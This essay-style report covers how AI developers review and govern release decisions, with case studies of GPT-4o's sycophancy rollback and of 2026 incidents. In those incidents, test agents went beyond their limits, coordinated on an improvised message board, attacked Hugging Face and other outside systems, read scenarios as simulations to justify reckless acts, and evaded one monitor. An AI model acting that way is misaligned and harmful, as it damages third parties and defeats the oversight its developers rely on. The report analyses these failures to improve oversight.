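People may also learn more by reviewing successes as well as failures. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi reported in 2005 that soldiers improved more at navigation when they discussed both than when they discussed only their failures. Navigation gives quick feedback, so the finding may not fully apply to releases, but by reviewing a successful release, a board can at least discover that it was lucky.

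### Lucky escapes

People often treat a near miss as a success. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission who had skipped safety checks to save time. The mission went smoothly in one version, survived a fault only by luck in another, and failed in a third. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission. In a second experiment, people who knew that earlier missions had survived a similar danger were more willing to take the risk themselves than people who didn't, although both groups had the same information about the odds.

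NASA's managers came to accept leaking seals and falling foam on the space shuttle because earlier flights had returned safely despite them. Similarly, an AI company's filter against dangerous biology questions might fail for six hours during which nobody happens to ask one. Staff could log this as "no harm" and carry on. If it happened three times, the log might make the filter seem less necessary.

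The wording of the log can encourage people to take precautions. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when a near miss looked like a disaster that had almost happened than when it looked like one they had avoided. A reviewer should therefore add a sentence to the log on what would have caused harm. For the filter, it might read: "One person with bad intentions, at any time between noon and six, would have got an answer."

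### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is an unusually frank review of a release decision. On 25 April, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

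Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none of them explicitly raised sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured it either. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

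That verdict is justified even without knowing the result. The user trial was a poor test for this fault because many people like being flattered, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well in it. OpenAI could have worked this out before the launch. It could also have spent a week finding out what bothered the testers, with little downside.

But a fair reviewer would want to know how often testers had felt that a model was off when nothing was wrong. If testers say this about every update, their doubts are weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often these false alarms occurred. It could start tracking them by asking each doubtful tester for the probability that something is wrong and scoring the answers later, as with the monthly forecasts.

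OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they are hard to measure and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer early versions to volunteers, test for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor. That decision fits the first promise, but does not show that the review caused it.

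OpenAI restored the old version in about a day because it hosted the model. It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

### Signals before the Hugging Face attack

In cybersecurity tests during 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went beyond their assigned limits and gained access to outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies then reviewed the incidents. OpenAI's documents are particularly useful here because they include dates on which its staff could have acted.

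| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found a serious compromise after an outage | Staff repaired the system, and tests resumed on 7 July |
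| 17 July | OpenAI learned that somebody had attacked Hugging Face | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first sighting to the correct explanation. The advice of 27 June came two weeks before the main attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders already knew by then that the agents were using an improvised message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not. As with the Challenger seals, people lower down knew something that the people above them needed to know. The July repair erased the board only as a side effect.

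Outcome bias makes it easy to condemn the staff who let the test continue. But suppose that pausing a test for a day does 1 unit of harm and an attack on another company does 1,000. Pausing is right if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 1,000. Staff who had just confirmed that agents were doing things they were not supposed to be able to do could hardly have put the chance lower than that. With these invented numbers, the advice to let the test continue was wrong even without hindsight. However, OpenAI does not report the reasons for the advice, and the staff may have had some that are not obvious from outside.

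In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Should have" implies that people had enough information to act, whereas "could have" leaves open whether anybody made a mistake. Reviewers should say which they mean for each signal.

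OpenAI is addressing the right problem by writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. If the new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts had covered the 27 June alert, staff would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the alert was genuine. The rule on restarting is just as important, because OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July without understanding what had gone wrong.

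### Who reviewed OpenAI independently

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except the general terms of their work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

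The outside researchers examined what the agents did. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned changes or the earlier incidents in training. No published outside review therefore covered the sighting in May or the advice not to stop the test in June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's report to 37, so the public knows far more about the agents' behavior than about the managers' behavior.

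The outsiders still made a difference. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They also explained the cause somewhat differently: OpenAI named the agents' search for ready-made answers as a primary driver, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A company that accepted only its own explanation might fix the wrong problem.

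METR acknowledges a conflict of interest that it could not remove. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation has the same conflict. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper studies, lasting weeks or months, of whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. Such a study should also interview the people who received the warnings.

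### Anthropic's second look

OpenAI misread its warnings, whereas Anthropic seems to have had nobody checking where its incidents would have shown up. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and reported three cases on 30 July. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. He complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July, or whether there were other cases.

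Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun, it realised that it had missed some, and these contained a fourth case, from January. In July, it had relied on AI agents to search for records because there were so many to cover and it wanted to report quickly, and the agents did not find the missing ones.

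Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search finds nearly everything. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is also consistent with a search that catches only about half of such cases.

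Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later tested this explanation by rerunning the models from points in the records with some of the evidence changed, which accident investigators cannot do with people. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

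An early review is useful even if parts of it turn out to be wrong, provided the company corrects it as openly as Anthropic did here. A company could label each finding in its first report as established, likely or unknown, and set a date for updating the report.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes. The company had relied largely on a single defence, setting up the test environment correctly. It now wants outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, state the limits of each exercise, and monitor the exercise live. Anthropic also found that staff reviewing its training environments had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. That resembles the advice at OpenAI on 27 June and suggests companies should regularly review a sample of the alerts their staff have closed.

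Both companies checked whether their new monitoring would have caught the incidents. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitoring behind its retrospective reviews, and a monitor improved this way is more likely to catch the incident used to improve it. Anthropic reports that one of its new kinds of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The failure is more useful to a decision maker than the successes because it identifies a safeguard that nobody should rely on alone.

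METR is to investigate these incidents too, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. It has an initial eight weeks, can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

### Eleven months without filters

A review can also find a false assumption behind decisions that seemed to have gone well. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that until April 2026 the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted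 these people, often without checks that could stop even less capable attackers.

For eleven months, a setting intended for internal use turned off both the filters and their logging on these platforms. There would have been no alarms even if somebody had asked how to make a weapon, so the lack of recorded misuse there was not evidence of safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of its kind, came out in February, while the filters were still off. Anthropic now acknowledges that it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it has changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. People who used the original rating to make decisions may have reasoned well, but the rating was based on the false assumption that the filters covered every important route to the models.

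Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had written in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

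That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest where misuse would be hardest to spot. Anthropic notes that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Somebody in that role could ask about weapons all day without seeming odd. The check found nothing in 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations, but at the 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been bad. Staff could have read them all in a few weeks at most.

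If the conclusion is right, these decisions belong with the 16 in the earlier table that were unsound but turned out well. Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, which is the right lesson to draw from a near miss.

Anthropic's review of its own report was less independent. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft left anything out. In 24 minutes the model produced several criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them in more detail. A company's own model can provide a quick extra review, but it is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust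 can request an external review of Anthropic's report but had not done so.

A decision file should therefore list the assumptions the decision depends on and the date somebody last checked each one. For the filters, the entry might be "every outsider's requests pass through them". An engineer could test this by sending a harmless marked request through each route to the model, including the contractors' platforms, and checking that the filter blocks it and the log records it. If somebody had done this in May 2025, they would have noticed the missing log entry and found the gap within an afternoon.

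## Holding decision makers to account

A review can establish that a board relied on a false assumption without settling what should happen to the people who relied on it. A chief executive who has to explain a decision to the board is answerable for it, and is also accountable if the board can respond by reversing the decision, changing the procedure or removing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this distinction to written records. They call the decision maker's name "decoration" if the record can change nothing, even though the name shows people whom to ask for an explanation.

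Before a release, a company should settle what explanation its decision makers must give and what consequences they may face, because people think differently, though not always better, when they expect to justify themselves.

### When accountability improves thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce errors of judgement, make no difference or make them worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. The person they answer to should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a good reason for asking and not have revealed a view. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical.

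Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested some of these conditions on 325 people in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Participants wrote down their thoughts about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, while others were anonymous. Half wrote their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards. The researchers scored the complexity of each answer from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who saw several sides of an issue and connected them.

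| Whom they expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Somebody whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had to answer to a stranger thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position. Those who had already taken one thought more simply, because they concentrated on defending themselves. People who thought before stating their opinions and knew the listener's politics moved those opinions towards the listener's. The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking is not always accurate, but the pattern is a reason for caution when designing a release meeting.

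The seven-step procedure for a go or no-go decision asks everyone to write down an estimate and a preferred option before the discussion. This stops people from copying each other, but it also commits them to a position they may then defend. They could reduce this risk by writing the best reasons for and against release first, and their preferred option last. The procedure also asks anybody whose answer has changed to explain why, which slightly discourages people from changing their minds. It would be better to ask everyone what they learned from the discussion, even if their answer stayed the same. The chief executive should not reveal a preference beforehand.

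### Process and outcome

Decision makers can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that most laboratory experiments favour process accountability. In a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, people who expected to explain their method in an interview gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who were rewarded for accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that pressure to be right adds stress without showing people how to be right. In another experiment, process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project, a mistake an executive could easily make after months of work on a model.

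Other experiments are less encouraging. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved simple judgements, but the advantage did not extend to complex ones, which require weighing pieces of evidence in combination. A later study's title states its result: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

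Patil and colleagues also doubt that the favourable results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people did not know what the examiner considered a good method, so they had to think of every likely criticism. Employees usually know what their managers want to see and can supply it without thinking. The experimenters may have treated the two groups differently, by interviewing one about its reasoning and only paying the other for results. Small changes in wording can affect how people respond, so a reviewer should probably begin with "help us understand why you see it this way" rather than "defend your decision".

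Outcome accountability did better in a much longer trial by the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers had the same training and could forecast up to 137 events over ten months. The researchers randomly assigned some to be scored on accuracy and others on their reasoning. The combined forecasts of the group scored on reasoning were about 18 per cent less accurate, although its explanations were more useful to other forecasters. Results arrived about three times a month, so those scored on accuracy could learn from their mistakes.

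An executive who approves four releases a year cannot learn that way. A company should therefore score the monthly practice forecasts on accuracy and judge release decisions mainly on the process. Several kinds of evidence support this conclusion, but none comes from people approving AI releases. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) advises testing new forms of accountability in phased field trials to check that the benefits exceed the harm. AI developers could do the same.

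### Defensive choices

The same penalty for a bad result can make an executive too cautious or too reckless, depending on how often investigators trace harm to its source. Suppose an executive gains 1 from any launch, in bonus and reputation, and loses 50 if investigators later trace serious harm to it. If they trace every case, the launch benefits the executive only when the chance of harm is below 2 per cent. If they trace one case in ten, it benefits the executive at any chance below 20 per cent. In the earlier example of waiting for a test, where a good release gains 100 and a bad one loses 1,000, an immediate release breaks even when the chance of harm is about 9 per cent. By that standard, the executive would be too cautious in the first case and too reckless in the second.

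Penalties for harmful outcomes will probably do least to discourage irreversible releases of model weights, because harm from downloaded weights is hard to trace. For more visible harm, Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that heavy personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An executive might similarly refuse every difficult release, or commission another report to help defend the decision.

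People may also defend the habits of their own department. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, describes how managers who must justify themselves can favour their own group's way of making decisions. This can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. In a release meeting, product managers might rely on user trials and safety staff on attack tests, each with their own colleagues in mind. Having everyone answer to the same outside reviewer should reduce this bias.

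### A record made before the decision takes effect

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer keep a record of every consequential decision and complete most of it before anyone acts. The record lists who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and who decided. It also states whether anyone can still stop or undo the decision, and the developer adds the outcome later. The owner must be a person, rather than a committee or a job title, so that others can ask them why they said yes.

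A record for the invented company in the 72-hour exercise might look like this, if its chair had halted the release of the weights:

| Entry | Completed record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Halt the open-weight release for seven days |
| Owner | Elena Marsh, chair of the board |
| Time of record | Thursday, 16:10, about 20 hours before the upload |
| Evidence | The biology test team found 12 dangerous successes in 200 trials. A check by hand raised this to 15. |
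| What we do not know | Whether the true rate is above our limit of 5 per cent. It could be anywhere from about 4.6 to 12 per cent. |
| Challenge 1 | An evaluator said the grading software might be wrong. Accepted. Experts reread all 200 answers, and we changed our estimate. |
| Challenge 2 | The head of product said a rival had released a similar model. Rejected, because the rival hosts its model and can withdraw it. The head of product still disagrees. |
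| Stop | Any director can cancel until the upload starts. Nobody can recall a copy. In a drill on 3 June, staff stopped a dummy upload in four minutes, before a complete copy was public. |
| Condition for release | The whole 95 per cent interval lies below 5 per cent |
| Building and checking | Building took 212 days. The independent check has taken 19 days and is not finished. |
| What happened | To be completed at the review in 30 days |

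This record takes perhaps an hour to write, and a reviewer could use it to judge the decision without relying on anyone's memory. The entry on stopping is probably the most useful because it gives the result of a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want companies to disclose when they have done neither. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stopped releases is less informative, because frequent stops could result from careful supervision or from poor work earlier on.

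OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. But it does not commit OpenAI to naming the person who accepted the risk or recording who objected.

The last figures in the table come from another part of the proposal, under which the developer would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. An independent body would define beforehand what the check must cover, so that it has a clear end. The developer would also publish a rule for what must be finished before the next training run or release. If building time fell from 200 days to 60 over three generations while checking time rose from 40 to 60, outsiders could see that checkers were under growing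 pressure. They could not conclude that any of the models was safe, because even a long check can be done badly.

Nobody has tried the whole arrangement at an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with fifty older practices, from football refereeing to missile crews' use of two keys, but offer these as illustrations, not as evidence that the arrangement would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

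They also predict several ways it could fail. Staff might log objections after the decision, when they can no longer affect it. A company might start the building clock late or define the check so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. Companies might also publish fluent answers that nobody can verify. An outsider with access to the original logs could detect much of this, but in the first stage of the proposal, each company would publish its answers without such an outsider. At that stage, the records would be most useful to the company's own board and reviewers.

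### One name and many contributors

Naming one owner of a decision can hide everyone else's responsibility. Hundreds of people contribute to a release, and a serious failure may result from small mistakes by several of them. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A company could also scapegoat the named person by dismissing them without changing the procedure that misled them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming a person keeps responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee. They say the record should also preserve the wider chain of people and evidence, including the many smaller decisions that made the release hard to avoid. This is a good answer if the record actually covers that chain.

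The Challenger launch shows how a record could still fail. The programme manager would have been an obvious owner, but nobody had told him about the engineers' objections to the seals. If he had completed a record honestly that night, it might have listed no challenges and made him look solely responsible for something he did not know. A company could guard against this by having every manager in the chain sign a short statement of the objections they had heard and whether they had passed them on. Larry Mulloy, who had heard the objections, would then have had to report them or leave them out of a signed document.

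The owner should also be the person with the authority to say yes or no, even if that is nearly always the chief executive. If the chief executive has privately decided to launch, naming the head of safety as the owner only shifts the blame to someone who didn't make the decision.

### Honest mistakes and people who object

Reviewers learn little if people expect punishment for telling them the truth. Suppose two companies each have 100 near misses a year. Staff report 60 at the company that treats honest mistakes fairly and 10 at the company that punishes them. A board that looked only at the reported totals would think the second company was six times safer. In a small hospital study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams reported more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them.

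US aviation has a formal rule that protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration can fine pilots or suspend their licences, but it generally does neither if a pilot broke a rule without meaning to and reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for staff who report a skipped test or a wrongly dismissed alert, while still disciplining anyone who falsified a result.

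Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge decision makers on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. An executive who did all this would have a good defence if a reasonable release went wrong. Ignoring a warning without giving a reason would be hard to defend even if no harm followed.

People who object need separate protection, because even a correct objection may anger everyone who wants to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues want challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release. The public record would name an executive who overrode a warning, but only an outside supervisor would know who gave the warning. No such supervisor exists yet, so a company that adopted only the record would still hold the names of the people who gave warnings. Hiding a name also doesn't protect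 the objector if, for example, only one biologist could have written the objection.

A more reliable safeguard would be to bar the company, for a set period such as two years, from dismissing, demoting or transferring a recorded objector without a board committee's approval. US rules already forbid nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, colleagues had to decide whether to believe the company's explanation. An independent finding would have helped them decide, whether it supported OpenAI or the researchers.

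### Who can look and who can stop

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Writing in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

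OpenAI's later agreements give four assessors narrower access than an employee has. At Anthropic, METR is to investigate the hacking incidents, but a temporary investigation does not by itself fulfil a promise of permanent access.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Models in training, code, technical documents and approved staff | The announced scope includes no power to stop a release | OpenAI controls their access |
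| OpenAI's board | Whatever reports it requests | Any release, by reversing the chief executive's decision | It does not have to review a release beforehand |
| An external auditor | Records covered by the contract, often after the event | Nothing directly, though it can refuse to endorse the records | The company usually pays it |
| The supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | What an employee can see | Very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a sealed environment | Nobody has created it |

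The board is the only existing check that can stop a release, but it depends on others to tell it when something is wrong. An easy improvement would be to let embedded assessors raise concerns directly with the board, which would then have to reply in writing before an irreversible release.

Developers would pay for the proposed supervisor through a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company would have a right to a quick appeal. At first the arrangement would rest on a contract, so a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect lasting supervision to need a law.

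People with the authority to stop something may also fail to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outside supervisor would need rehearsals as much as a chief executive does, including rehearsals of cases where stopping is expensive and the evidence is incomplete.

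### Laws and the White House accord

Legal duties mostly bind companies, not the individuals who make their decisions. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Union's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks "for EU purposes", but the *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't describe any power for that board to stop a release.

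| Rule | Date | Whom it binds | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
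| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025. The EU has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026. | Developers that sign it. The AI Act also binds those that do not. | Under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None |

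California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, follow it, and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and report them, and requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous reporting channel. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is also small for these companies, at two and a half times the value of the free model access that METR accepted for its investigation at OpenAI.

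New York's law has similar aims. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign are expected to assign responsibility for serious risks at each level of the organisation, provide enough staff and resources, and not retaliate against people who raise concerns. The EU has by far the strongest financial sanction of the four because its fine is based on turnover.

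The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still be useful if the auditors published their findings.

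None of these four appears to require training for the people who approve a deployment. The EU code's provision on adequate staff and resources comes closest, but a company could meet it without training its chief executive. California's approach may discourage specific promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in its framework but not for omitting one the law does not require. Legislators could change this by requiring each framework to state how, and how often, the company prepares the people who approve releases. A company that did nothing would then have to say so publicly, and one that promised an annual rehearsal could be fined for skipping it.

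## How preparation differs between settings

Rules for organisations that use AI require more training than the rules for AI developers. The US military must train the people who use its autonomous weapons, and the European Union's AI Act will require training for people who oversee high-risk AI systems in places such as hospitals and benefit offices. What these people need to practise depends mainly on what they can still do after the decision. The comparison below is partly inferred, and its times are rough.

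| | Hosted model | Open-weight release | Armed forces | Hospital, company or public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody can undo | What users have obtained and what agents have changed | Every downloaded copy | Deaths, destruction and any escalation that follows | Harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrongly refused benefit |
| Time available | Weeks for a launch, minutes or hours for a withdrawal | As long as the developer allows before publication, none afterwards | Months or years to approve a weapon, sometimes minutes to use it | Months to buy a system, often seconds to accept its advice |
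| Who decides | Executives, and on-call staff in an emergency | Executives | Senior officials approve the weapon, commanders and operators use it | Managers buy the system, staff use it |
| What they can rehearse | The launch, the alarm and the withdrawal | The decision and stopping the upload | The review, and use of the weapon in exercises | Spotting bad advice and working without the system |
| Who checks | The board and invited assessors | The same people, but only before publication | Testers, lawyers and Congress | Managers, regulators and courts |

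### Hosted models

A developer that hosts its model can give a few people access, watch what happens and then withdraw that access. Its executives therefore need to judge how long each stage of access should last, and its staff need to be able to end a stage quickly.

Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, and the first users hold 10,000 conversations a day. The fault has a 63 per cent chance of appearing on the first day and a 95 per cent chance of appearing within three days. If the monitoring recognises only half of the cases, the stage has to last six days to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the fault. An executive who hears that "the pilot went well" should ask how many conversations it covered and what share of faults the monitoring would have caught.

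After a full release, with 10 million conversations a day, the same fault would appear about 1,000 times a day. Withdrawing the model in an hour instead of a day would reduce the number of cases in the meantime from about 1,000 to about 40. But a fast withdrawal helps only once somebody has understood the problem. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it took eight weeks to work out what its agents were doing in the Hugging Face case. On-call staff should probably spend more of their practice on recognising a problem than on switching the model off. A trainer could give them a mix of real past alerts and false ones, then score them on the problems they miss and the pauses they order needlessly.

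Executives may hesitate to withdraw a model that customers depend on. They can make withdrawing it easier by keeping the previous version ready and telling customers in advance how a withdrawal would work.

Military customers' own staff need to know when and how to stop an AI model, because its developer may be unable to withdraw it on its own authority. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

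### Open-weight releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct a mistake later. Its executives have to judge what strangers might do with the model over several years, including people who retrain it to be dangerous.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous others could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe deliberately making the larger model more dangerous. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then to perform tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. They also trained a version to solve hacking challenges. The altered model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level of danger. It was slightly more capable in biology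 than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do.

Before OpenAI decided to release the model, outside experts reviewed the method, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below the High level. In July, Sam Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that nobody could pull the weights back once they were released.

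The tests still gave only a lower bound on the danger. OpenAI had skilled staff and plenty of computing power, but an attacker may have years to work on the model and tools that did not exist in 2025. Comparing a model with other open-weight models can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. If each release adds 5 per cent to the most dangerous ability available, every developer can call its own contribution marginal, yet fourteen releases would almost double that ability. Executives should therefore compare a model with a fixed limit as well as with its rivals.

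OpenAI documented its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra in more detail, but Astra was a hosted model, and its restrictions on cyber abilities would have been impossible with open weights. When OpenAI revised the system card after the launch, it could still have changed the safeguards. A developer that discovered limits in its tests after publishing weights could only have warned people.

An open-weight developer can still get some of the benefit of staged access by hosting the model for a few months before releasing the weights. It would learn how ordinary users behave and which attacks they find, but not what people could do by retraining the weights, so it would still need tests like those on gpt-oss. Before approving the release, executives should be able to say how skilled the test attackers were, how much computing power they used, and what improvement in tools would reverse the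 tests' conclusion. They should also decide whom to warn if somebody finds a dangerous ability the day after release.

### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves after somebody activates them. The United States does not prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials have to approve each one twice:

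1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. It must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator. The officials also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
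2. Before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now check the results of realistic tests, the full legal review, and whether staff can reprogramme the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. They also check that somebody will monitor it and that operators and commanders have adequate training.

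An approval covers only what the officials examined. If a new version has substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, it needs a new review. AI developers could copy this rule, so that approval of an agent for office work would not cover one with access to a power station.

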